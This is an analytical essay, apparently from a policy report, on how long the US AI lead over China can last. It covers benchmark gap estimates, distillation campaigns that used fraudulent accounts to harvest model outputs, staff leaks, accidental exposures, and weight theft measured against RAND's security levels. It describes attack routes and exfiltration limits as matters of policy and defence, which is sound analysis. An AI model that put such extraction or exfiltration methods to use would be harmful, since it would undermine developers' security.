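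A model's price puts a rough ceiling on what it costs to run, provided the seller isn't making a loss. Its speed is a clue to its size, because the chips must read the weights in use from memory for every token they produce. A fast model on a known type of chip probably uses fewer weights, although the operator can also gain speed by spreading the work over more chips.

A released model's price can be a misleading guide to its efficiency. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared the cost of a simulated cyberattack that used 100 million tokens. The attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model may be far more efficient than Opus, but the seventyfold difference could also reflect prices set below cost. According to the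 House Homeland Security Committee, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses with the support of state funds and subsidised compute.

Developers also publish system cards or model cards, which describe a model's risks, how they tested it and sometimes how they trained it. Moonshot's card for Kimi K3, as NVIDIA summarises it, discloses that the company trained the model with compact 4-bit weights from an early stage of post-training, but omits the size and sources of the training data. Delaney and Acharya note that Google's card for Gemini 2.5 put its security in line with the second of five levels defined by RAND. The fifth level would stop the world's best attackers, so a foreign intelligence service would find this disclosure useful.

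### Measurements of the gap

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published on May 1, 2026, explains its method in the most detail. The evaluators treated models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of solving the task is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, which came from 35 models and 16 sets of tasks. It reports ability in points, and each additional 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds on any given task were about 14 times V4 Pro's. The American model closest to V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

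Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index to measure the gap between Chinese and American models. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model available and counts the time since the best American model last scored no more than a point higher. The gap averaged seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. The longest gap was 14 months, because no Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024. A newer Epoch study compares open-weight models with closed ones, which in practice mostly means comparing Chinese models with American ones.

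UK AISI tests only hacking. It gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and had them attack a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Evaluator and period | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to December 2025 | Best Chinese and best American models | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models | 4 months on average |
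| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier American models | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in hacking |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and earlier closed models, in hacking | 4 months on short tasks, 7 on the long attack |

Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026. According to scaling01, it beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 on 12. K3 did less well in a joint British and American test a week later. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that K3 was given 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. It never managed to run code of its choice on the target, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. K3 completed a simulated network attack once in ten attempts,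 and the strongest closed models completed it six or seven times.

### Why the estimates differ

Published estimates vary widely. The Center for a New American Security's report, as translated by Huxiu, puts China three to twelve months behind. Much of the variation comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own results implied that V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI's implied eight.

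On three sets of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96% or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored between 96% and 100%. Both models solve nearly all of these problems, so the scores cannot show which is better. But on PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so developers cannot train their models for it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but GLM-5.2 scored 42% on PortBench, well below the older Opus 4.6, which scored 60%.

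The average lag also depends on how catching up is defined. In its newer study, Epoch AI counts an open model as level with a closed one unless the closed model is significantly better, which gives the average of four months. If the open model had to score higher, the average would be six months. Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 on its release in April 2026, below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached five months earlier.

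Percentages often make the gap look smaller. Fudan University cites a 2.7% difference in March 2026 on Arena, which ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. China Daily, a state newspaper, reported a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) and called it the lowest on record. Neither percentage can be converted into months, and people choosing between two answers may not notice an ability that only shows in long or difficult work.

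The evaluators also have interests. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant, while CAISI's chart shows it widening. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results, so it could not have picked them by their results, though other forms of selection remain possible. UK AISI found that the gap in hacking, which was six to ten months for most of 2025, had since narrowed. For general ability, CAISI's estimate of six to eight months is probably a better guide than Epoch's four, because Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests.

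The gap in a single field can close much faster. In August 2026 Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that nobody can assume a safe six-month lead in such fields anymore. Its evidence on this point came from a competitor of Z.ai, but Z.ai's own warning makes the claim more plausible.

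### Distillation

A released model can also help a rival catch up through distillation. The rival sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The answers may include worked reasoning, code or records of how the model used software tools. The rival does not get the weights or the training recipe, but its model can acquire skills that would have taken much longer to develop from scratch.

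DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how well distillation can work. DeepSeek used R1 to prepare about 800,000 examples and trained several smaller models on them. One with 32 billion weights solved 72.6% of the problems in a school mathematics competition, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, which is ordinary and legitimate. American labs object when others distill their models without permission.

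Models distilled from another model's answers do not match the full capabilities of the original, according to White House science adviser Michael Kratsios (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). They can keep its dangerous abilities while losing much of the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, according to Just Security. A rival also learns little about how to build the next model, because the answers contain no record of the experiments used to develop the original.

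In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to Chinese labs, while Google described an attack with 100,000 queries. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew.

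DeepSeek had already answered an earlier version of the charge. In the later edition of its R1 paper, it wrote that V3's pre-training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained answers from OpenAI's models, but DeepSeek said it had not included them on purpose. This doesn't settle the later accusations, which concern reasoning, coding and using software tools, skills that labs mostly teach in post-training.

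It is unclear how much of China's progress is due to distillation. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, according to CyberScoop. But the figures they published cover requests and accounts, and do not show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without distillation. If each of Anthropic's 16 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, they would total 16 billion tokens, about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. That is far too little to replace pre-training, but 16 million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to distil R1.

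Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that China is close behind because of talented researchers, gaps in export controls, and distillation. The company thinks closing those gaps and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. If the lead is now about eight months, the gaps and distillation together would account for four to 16 months of catching up. Anthropic does not estimate their effects separately, and it would benefit commercially from both measures.

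Kimi K3 does well on common benchmarks but poorly at building attacks, and The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the difference. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, similarly thinks open models can look strong while lacking some of the closed models' ability to generalise, though he co-founded Anthropic and is hardly neutral. K3's results are only indirect evidence of distillation, because a shortage of chips, or training aimed at public tests, would produce much the same pattern. Distillation probably explains part of how quickly Chinese labs acquire new skills, but it explains less of how they train large models. If K3 beats every American model it could have learned from on any test, distillation cannot account for that result.

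### The cost of holding a model back

A lab that doesn't sell a model can hide how far it has advanced and prevent others from distilling the model. But it gives up the revenue, along with the customer complaints and usage records that help improve the next version. At the rate of Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, holding back every model for eight months would cost the company about $31 billion, though selling older models would reduce the loss. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the need to pay for training pushes labs to release models often and promote them even when the improvement is small.

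A release is also hard to take back. When a government order led Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, anyone who had already tested them kept the results.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, who could use it to repair their software. With its help, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Restricting access did not hide the model's capabilities, because Anthropic announced what it could do. A Chinese security analyst responded that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun. To hide the model's capabilities, Anthropic would also have needed every partner to keep quiet about them.

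A lab gives up less by holding a model back if it can use the model internally. Delaney and Acharya describe a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and reserved for its engineers. They expect labs to keep more of their best systems internal as those systems get better at AI research, since selling them would give competitors the same help. Labs already withhold models stronger than the ones they release, so released models show outsiders only a lower bound on what the labs can build.

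Chinese labs may do the same. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that these labs seemed to be moving away from open release, and the House committee says Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. If they do, the published gap would be between the models each country had chosen to sell, and the true lead could be longer or shorter.

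## Staff who move, talk or make mistakes

A lab that keeps its best model off the market still has to trust the people who built it. Even if no foreign intelligence service has recruited any of them, they can take a job with a competitor, mention a result to a friend or leave a file where outsiders can open it.

A single conversation may be enough to leak an important insight. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, including current and former researchers at frontier labs. The researchers generally believed that some individual insights could let a rival train models ten times as efficiently, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. Harris and Harris, though outsiders, heard about secret training runs through friends as early as 2020.

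### What the law can stop

Files and code belong to the old employer. American trade secret law lets a company sue anyone who takes, discloses or uses information that it has made a reasonable effort to protect. But employees may keep using their general skill and experience, and the boundary between that and a trade secret is vague. A researcher who has spent a year learning that an approach fails can warn a new employer against it without copying any code, and the old employer would struggle to prove that this had happened.

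In many American states, a company can use a non-compete clause to bar a departing employee from working for a rival for a time. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce such clauses against employees since 1872. Its courts also won't stop someone from taking a job on the grounds that they would inevitably use their old employer's secrets there.

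In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that Li had admitted stealing secrets about its Grok chatbot to take to OpenAI. The next month it sued OpenAI as well, mostly pointing out that eight xAI employees had left for OpenAI at about the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the second suit in February 2026 because xAI had not alleged that OpenAI encouraged any theft or that the new hires had used stolen secrets there, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses xAI Trade-Secrets Suit Against Rival OpenAI for Now* (2026).

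xAI revised its complaint, and Lin dismissed it for good on June 15. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin considered questions about a new hire's past projects a routine part of hiring. xAI had also failed to show that OpenAI's engineers knew Li might have disclosed anything confidential, according to ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Li also faced an FBI investigation, so an individual who takes files still runs a serious risk. The company that hires them runs much less.

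Apple has got further with its case against OpenAI, which is about hardware. Its allegations of July 10 include an unreturned laptop and dozens of downloaded files, according to the Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). In August Apple accused at least 11 more former employees of keeping or using its information. OpenAI and the two former employees deny wrongdoing, and OpenAI countersued on November 27. It said that 400 people had left Apple to join it, and that one had returned to Apple after six months with OpenAI's secrets. Apple says a court has already ordered OpenAI to stop using Apple's confidential information, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026). The trial will start in July 2027.

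Lawsuits over stolen secrets move slowly compared with AI progress. xAI's suit against OpenAI lasted nine months, about as long as the American lead over China. An early court order can stop a company from using a stolen document, but it can't make an engineer forget what was in it, and the order would be hard to enforce against a lab in Beijing.

### Researchers from abroad

Labs do not publish the nationalities of their researchers. A senior researcher at a leading American lab told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers were foreign-born and that a fairly high share were Chinese nationals. This is one anonymous person's estimate, and many foreign-born researchers have become American citizens.

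Public data suggest that many top AI researchers in the United States come from China. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers who had papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers working at American institutions, 38% had taken their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. When Meta set up a new AI lab in mid-2025, an internal memo named 11 recruits. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to the New York Times.

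Most Chinese researchers who come to America stay. The Carnegie Endowment, another think tank, followed 100 leading Chinese researchers who were at American universities or companies in 2019 and found that 87 were still at American universities or companies in 2025. Few go back, but some who do are senior. In 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead AI research at ByteDance, and Yao Shunyu, who had worked at OpenAI, became chief AI scientist at Tencent.

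China has begun to restrict its AI staff from leaving the country. Early in 2026, DeepSeek's researchers came under informal travel controls. By May the controls covered other private companies, whose top engineers had to hand their passports to their employers, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) names Alibaba among them and says that affected staff need official approval to go abroad. In September, the Ukrainian site InternetUA relayed a Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing talent after Meta bought the Chinese start-up Manus for $2 billion, a deal that Beijing then forced it to undo.

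Formal rules followed on September 15. The New Indian Express's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that citizens who break the rules on importing and exporting technology can now be banned from leaving the country. Another provision can keep people in China for six months to three years after they return if their illegal activities abroad endangered national security. The advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026) notes that the authorities judge such cases by what the person did abroad.

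These restrictions protect little of what Chinese labs know, because the labs publish many of their methods. The restrictions mainly keep tacit knowledge, and the people who have it, in China. They could also backfire, since ambitious young researchers may leave before they become important enough for the government to stop them.

### The chance that nobody talks

A simple formula shows how the number of people who know a secret affects its survival. Suppose that N people know it and that each has the same small chance p of revealing it in a year, independently of the others. The chance that the secret holds for t years is then:

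e^(−pNt)

The best-known estimate of p comes from *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016). Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that large conspiracies such as a faked moon landing would soon have come to light. The estimate uses three real scandals that insiders exposed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study of untreated syphilis in Black men, and faulty forensic science at the FBI. For each, Grimes took the number of people who might have known and the years until exposure, and assumed that the secret had at least an even chance of coming out by then.

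PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gave the lowest leak rate, about 4 in a million per person per year. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave a rate 60 times higher. At the PRISM rate, a secret shared by 5,000 people has a 98% chance of lasting a year. At a rate a hundred times higher, the chance is 14%.

Grimes's own equation also gives 98% for the first case, but 42% for the second. It caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know the secret, so even a secret known to everyone on Earth would have a 37% chance of lasting a year. That makes no sense, so the simpler formula is better for large groups and high rates. According to Little Atoms, several statisticians thought the paper's mathematics was wrong. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations for groups that change in size but left the cap in place.

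The estimate of p has bigger problems than the equation. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that Grimes used only secrets that came out, which makes people look more likely to talk than they are. Counting an agency's whole staff has the opposite effect. If only 1,000 of the NSA's 30,000 employees knew about PRISM, the true rate was 30 times higher than the estimate. The cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers, for example, had published their work in medical journals.

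Most of the differences between staff at AI labs and the people in Grimes's cases make leaks more likely. To expose PRISM, Edward Snowden had to copy documents, flee the country and persuade newspapers to publish, whereas an AI researcher can reveal a lab's methods just by taking a better-paid job and being useful in it. Grimes also counted only leaks that reached the public, but a method loses its value as soon as one capable rival learns it, and the lab may never find out. The risk is lower in one respect, because all three scandals involved conduct that an insider might feel obliged to expose, while an efficient training method gives staff no moral reason to leak it.

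The Carnegie figures allow a rough guess at how often secrets leak through job changes. Thirteen of the 100 researchers left American institutions in six years, or about 2% a year. If half of them took a valuable method to a Chinese lab, p would be about 1%, 2,500 times Grimes's low estimate. That is probably too high for a typical secret, because most researchers do not know one worth taking and some who leave will keep quiet.

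| Chance that each person leaks in a year | 50 people know | 500 people know | 5,000 people know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 in a million | over 99.9% | 99.8% | 98% |
| 4 in 10,000 | 98% | 82% | 14% |
| 1 in 100 | 61% | under 1% | practically none |

*Chance that a secret lasts one year*

Nobody knows which row describes a frontier lab. If it is the first, a lab hardly needs to worry about its staff. In the other two, the outcome depends largely on whether Aschenbrenner is right that a breakthrough can stay within a group of dozens. If a rival would find a method unaided in eight months, 50 people who each had a 1% chance per year of leaking it would have a 72% chance of keeping it secret until then.

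### Accidental exposure

Vetting does little to prevent honest mistakes, and several by frontier labs have become public. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret access keys. That spring, the journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had posted an access key on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. For about two months, the key let anyone who found it use unreleased versions of Grok, as well as models apparently built to work with internal data from SpaceX and Tesla.

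In March 2026, a mistake revealed Anthropic's Claude Mythos model before the company had announced it. Someone had misconfigured the system Anthropic used to publish its website, leaving nearly 3,000 unpublished files in a store that outsiders could search. One was a draft announcement that described Mythos as more capable than any model Anthropic had released and warned about its hacking abilities. After Fortune found the draft and asked about it, Anthropic blamed human error and confirmed that it was testing the model with some customers.

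Less than a week later, on March 31, Anthropic released an update to its programming assistant, Claude Code, with a file that let anyone reconstruct the source code. Developers copied some 500,000 lines before the company could withdraw the update. The code showed how Anthropic's software directs the model through long tasks and revealed unannounced features.

None of these accidents released the weights of a frontier model. The Mythos draft revealed that a model existed and roughly how capable it was, and the Claude Code file revealed part of a method. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, so the draft exposed the model less than two weeks early. The same mistake would have ruined a government plan to hide the model for a year.

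Two such accidents in two years at Anthropic, which had an average of perhaps 2,500 staff, amount to 4 per 10,000 people a year. That matches the middle row of the table. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic had more accidents than most labs and presumably guards its training methods more carefully than a draft web page. But it suggests that Grimes's low estimate is too optimistic for a company that publishes software and web pages every day.

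### Smaller circles, longer waits and vetting

The simplest remedy is to tell fewer people. OpenAI did this while developing o1, according to the Financial Times. Staff could discuss the project in shared offices only after checking that everyone present belonged to the "tent", the group allowed to know about it. The results were mixed. Reuters reported on the project in November 2023 under an early name, Q*, and again in July 2024 under the code name Strawberry. Ten months before o1's release, readers knew that OpenAI was working on reasoning, but neither report explained how to train a reasoning model.

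A lab can also split a method between groups so that no group knows all of it. Suppose 100 people know a method and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a year. The secret then has a 37% chance of lasting the year. If the lab divides the method into two parts, each useless without the other, and gives each part to 50 people, a rival needs a leak from both groups. The secret's chance of lasting the year rises to about 85%.

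That result is optimistic, because someone has to combine the parts in a training run and will then know the whole method. Splitting the method also slows research. Groups that cannot see one another's results repeat failed experiments and miss ideas that would have worked together. If these rules made a lab 20% slower, it would lose about 2.4 months of its lead every year to a rival that kept its pace. A leak could easily shorten the lead by less than that. It therefore makes sense to restrict a few details that are hard to rediscover and leave most of the research open within the company.

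Longer notice periods let a departing researcher's knowledge go out of date. Google DeepMind has reportedly had some staff in Britain sign non-competes of up to a year, and it keeps paying them during that time. A year is longer than the present American lead, so much of what they knew would be old by the time they started elsewhere. Paying 100 researchers $5 million each to wait would cost $500 million, about 5% of what Anthropic spent on research computing in half a year. A lab could probably afford that, but the country would lose the work of 100 of its best researchers while they waited. Candidates might also prefer a competitor that did not require a wait, and a California court might treat the requirement as another non-compete.

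Of these measures, vetting hurts recruitment the most. Harris and Harris want detailed checks on researchers' families and travel, continuous monitoring of their communications, and reviews of their personal phones and laptops. They would also move sensitive work away from cities, where eavesdropping is easy. They admit that this would slow research and put some people off, but expect many of the best researchers to accept it because they see their work as a calling. They offer no survey to support that expectation, and they favour a national AI project that would need such rules.

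The rules would affect foreign researchers most. Harris and Harris recognise this and propose expanding a programme that lets American national laboratories give foreign scientists limited access to secret work. But people can take offence before anyone excludes them. In 2025 another researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind, partly because he objected to the company's hostile statements about China.

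Turning away a suspected researcher can also do more harm than the leak it was meant to prevent. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. It kept him under partial house arrest for five years and then let him leave for China, where he led the development of the country's first ballistic missiles.

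## Espionage and the theft of model weights

Foreign intelligence services deliberately seek information that also leaks by chance when employees change jobs or make careless mistakes. Spies can learn how well the leading country's unreleased models perform or how its labs trained them, but stealing a copy of the weights gives the thief's country the capability itself.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists two requirements for running stolen weights: enough compute, and the model's architecture, or the layout of its network, which a thief might work out from the weights. Running one copy takes little compute. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two ordinary servers with eight chips each could hold and run it. By that measure, Huawei's site at Horinger could run about 5,000 copies at once. That would be plenty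 for a government's hackers, weapons designers or AI researchers, though not enough for a chatbot as popular as ChatGPT.

Governments may also react differently to the two kinds of theft. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) sketch a ladder of hostile acts between AI powers. Reading a lab's messages is on the lowest rung, and stealing weights is one rung higher, next to covert sabotage of a training run.

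Weights are easier to guard than methods, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe as spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A lab can keep its weights in a few places and let staff use the model without letting them copy it.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and breaking into buildings. It then defined five security levels based on which attackers each should stop.

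| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Standard commercial security products and access controls |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights only on guarded servers, with a log of every sensitive use |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Few people with access, and software that makes copying difficult |
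| 4 | Most routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, and four independent layers of defence |
| 5 | Most of the few operations to which the strongest states give top priority | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone and eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

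One of the disputed measures was limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. Both sides seem to have been partly right. Copying a terabyte (8 × 10^12 bits) through a connection limited to a million bits per second would take about three months. At roughly 32 bits per token, the same connection could carry about 30,000 tokens a second, enough for some 600 people to use the model at once. A lab could therefore impose this limit on a model that only its researchers use. But a service handling a million conversations at once would need about 1.6 billion bits per second, and at that speed someone could copy a terabyte in under an hour and a half.

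Labs reveal little about where they stand on RAND's scale. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, could only give a personal estimate because the labs had not said. Google has been more open than most. In 2024, Google DeepMind rated itself 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4, according to *Situational Awareness*. The level 2 security that Google later claimed for Gemini 2.5 is not meant to stop insiders. Anthropic's 2025 security standard for its strongest models covered insiders and organised criminals, but not state operations aimed specifically at the company.

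Indirect evidence from 2026 suggests that no lab has reached level 5. In March, a non-profit group called the SL5 Task Force published *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft of what level 5 would require. The head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic contributed to it. The group wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, a target that would make little sense if any of them had already done so.

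### Cases that reached court

The best-documented theft from a frontier lab was committed by Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined Google in 2019. According to prosecutors, Ding began taking confidential files in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. He took thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the software that its data centers use to train large models. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted him of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

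Economic espionage requires proof that the thief meant the theft to benefit a foreign government or knew that it would. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out Ding's seven economic espionage convictions for lack of such proof and let his other seven convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the trial produced no sign that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government. The ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

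Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October, the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

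The stolen documents covered compute and methods, and Ding did not take the weights of any frontier model. The case proves that a Google employee could remove a large amount of valuable information, but not that China's intelligence services were involved. Still, if someone so disorganised could take thousands of pages, a professional service could presumably do better.

Prosecutors have had trouble proving state involvement in other industries too. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old economic espionage case against Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and gave up the right to bring the charges again, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Individuals are easier to convict. Chenguang Gong, an engineer, took more than 3,600 files from a Los Angeles-area company, including some on sensors for detecting missile launches. He pleaded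 guilty to one count of trade secret theft and received a 46-month sentence, the US Department of Justice announced. Convictions are a poor measure of how much states steal because they mostly reflect which employees got caught.

The known losses of weights happened after developers had given copies to outsiders, and did not require a foreign spy. RAND counts one case, arguably two, in which a model that was among the best of its time leaked permanently. Meta's first Llama model appeared online in 2023, soon after the company began sharing it with selected researchers. A model from the French company Mistral followed in January 2024, through an employee of a customer with early access.

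### Claims that rest on unnamed sources

Harris and Harris make much stronger claims. They write that the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all American frontier labs. Insiders told them that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher said people at their lab joked that it was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, quoted in Situational Awareness, assumed that China was downloading all American AI research and code every night.

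None of this is proof. Andreessen called it an assumption, and the insiders in Harris and Harris's account are anonymous, so outsiders cannot ask them how they knew. The public incidents that Harris and Harris cite, including Ding's theft and a Chinese group's deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, show that people tried to steal from American companies and sometimes succeeded, but not that anyone obtained a frontier model's weights. Harris and Harris also favour a national project, which would be easier to justify if every lab had already lost its secrets.

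The Chinese distillation campaigns are some evidence against the claim about weights. A lab with the weights could have run the model itself and produced as many answers as it liked, without fake accounts or the risk of being blocked. This suggests that the Chinese labs did not have the weights of the models they were distilling, though Chinese intelligence might have the weights and refuse to share them with companies.

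The claim that spies have reached the labs in some form is much easier to believe. In 2023 an intruder broke into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. A capable intelligence service would have had good reason to try the same.

### Whether a lab can keep out a major state

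Aschenbrenner argues that securing the labs will require government help. A security expert told him that even after an all-out private effort, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project could push the chance below 10%. Aschenbrenner does not expect China to try that hard until it grasps how important the technology is, so labs would have some time to improve their security. For now, he says, they only need to stay ahead of China's current efforts.

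He also accepts that security would slow research. A lab that became 10% slower might lose customers to its competitors, but if every American lab slowed by the same amount, the country would keep most of its speed and stop giving away the results.

A rough calculation can test that argument. A leader that works 10% more slowly loses 1.2 months of its lead each year to a rival whose pace is unchanged. If a theft would wipe out an eight-month lead, the slowdown is worthwhile when it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than 15 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 8). If a theft would shorten the lead by only four months, the threshold is 30 points. Lowering the chance of theft from likely to below 10% would pass either test, so Aschenbrenner's reasoning holds if the measures work as well as his expert believes and slow a lab by no more than a tenth.

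Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang consider security against a superpower implausible and would settle for stopping well-resourced terrorists and employees who want to release the weights on principle. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They argue that blocking every route a state's spies could use might take years. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many other researchers would struggle to get a security clearance. Excluding these people would send talent abroad, and the remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated.

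They also worry less than Aschenbrenner about a rival state having the weights. A public leak seems worse to them, because terrorists could then use the model and nobody could withdraw it. Their wider strategy depends on imperfect security, because they want each superpower to be able to spy on and sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI, which would deter both from trying. Someone who rejects that strategy has less reason to accept their lower aim for security.

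Both sides can cite descriptions of level 5. *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, an AI Frontiers article by Tschirhart and Stockton, describes data centers modelled on the sealed rooms where officials handle classified documents. They would have thick concrete walls, armed guards and no connection to outside networks, and visitors could not bring in even a fitness tracker. Background checks could take months or years, and monitoring would continue afterwards. The lab would also need to inspect its suppliers for hidden flaws in the equipment.

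Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker with about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion. Their draft would place the weights in isolated enclaves that run only approved code. Each enclave would occupy a single site, and staff would move large amounts of data between sites on encrypted drives. That could prevent developers from training one model across several data centers, as they do now. The draft also requires AI chips with protections that commercial chips do not yet fully provide. Labs would have to start years ahead, because chips and buildings cannot be redesigned in a few months.

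But Sella Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, told AI Frontiers that the strictest measures would affect only small groups, because most of a lab's work does not require direct access to the full weights. This considerably weakens the objection about foreign researchers, since a lab could bar most of its staff from copying the weights without dismissing anyone.

It does not answer the objection for methods, because the researchers who invent a method have to know it. It also does not settle whether a company can vet even the small group well enough. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private checks would be enough or the company would need government help.

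Level 5 also does not cover models that customers use, a gap that better vetting cannot close. The isolated network in the draft is for training models and using them internally, but such a model has to answer customers over the internet. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect a model to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Level 5 therefore suits a lab that gets most of its value from using AI in its own research. A lab that depends on customers would have to move each model to less secure servers before earning money from it.

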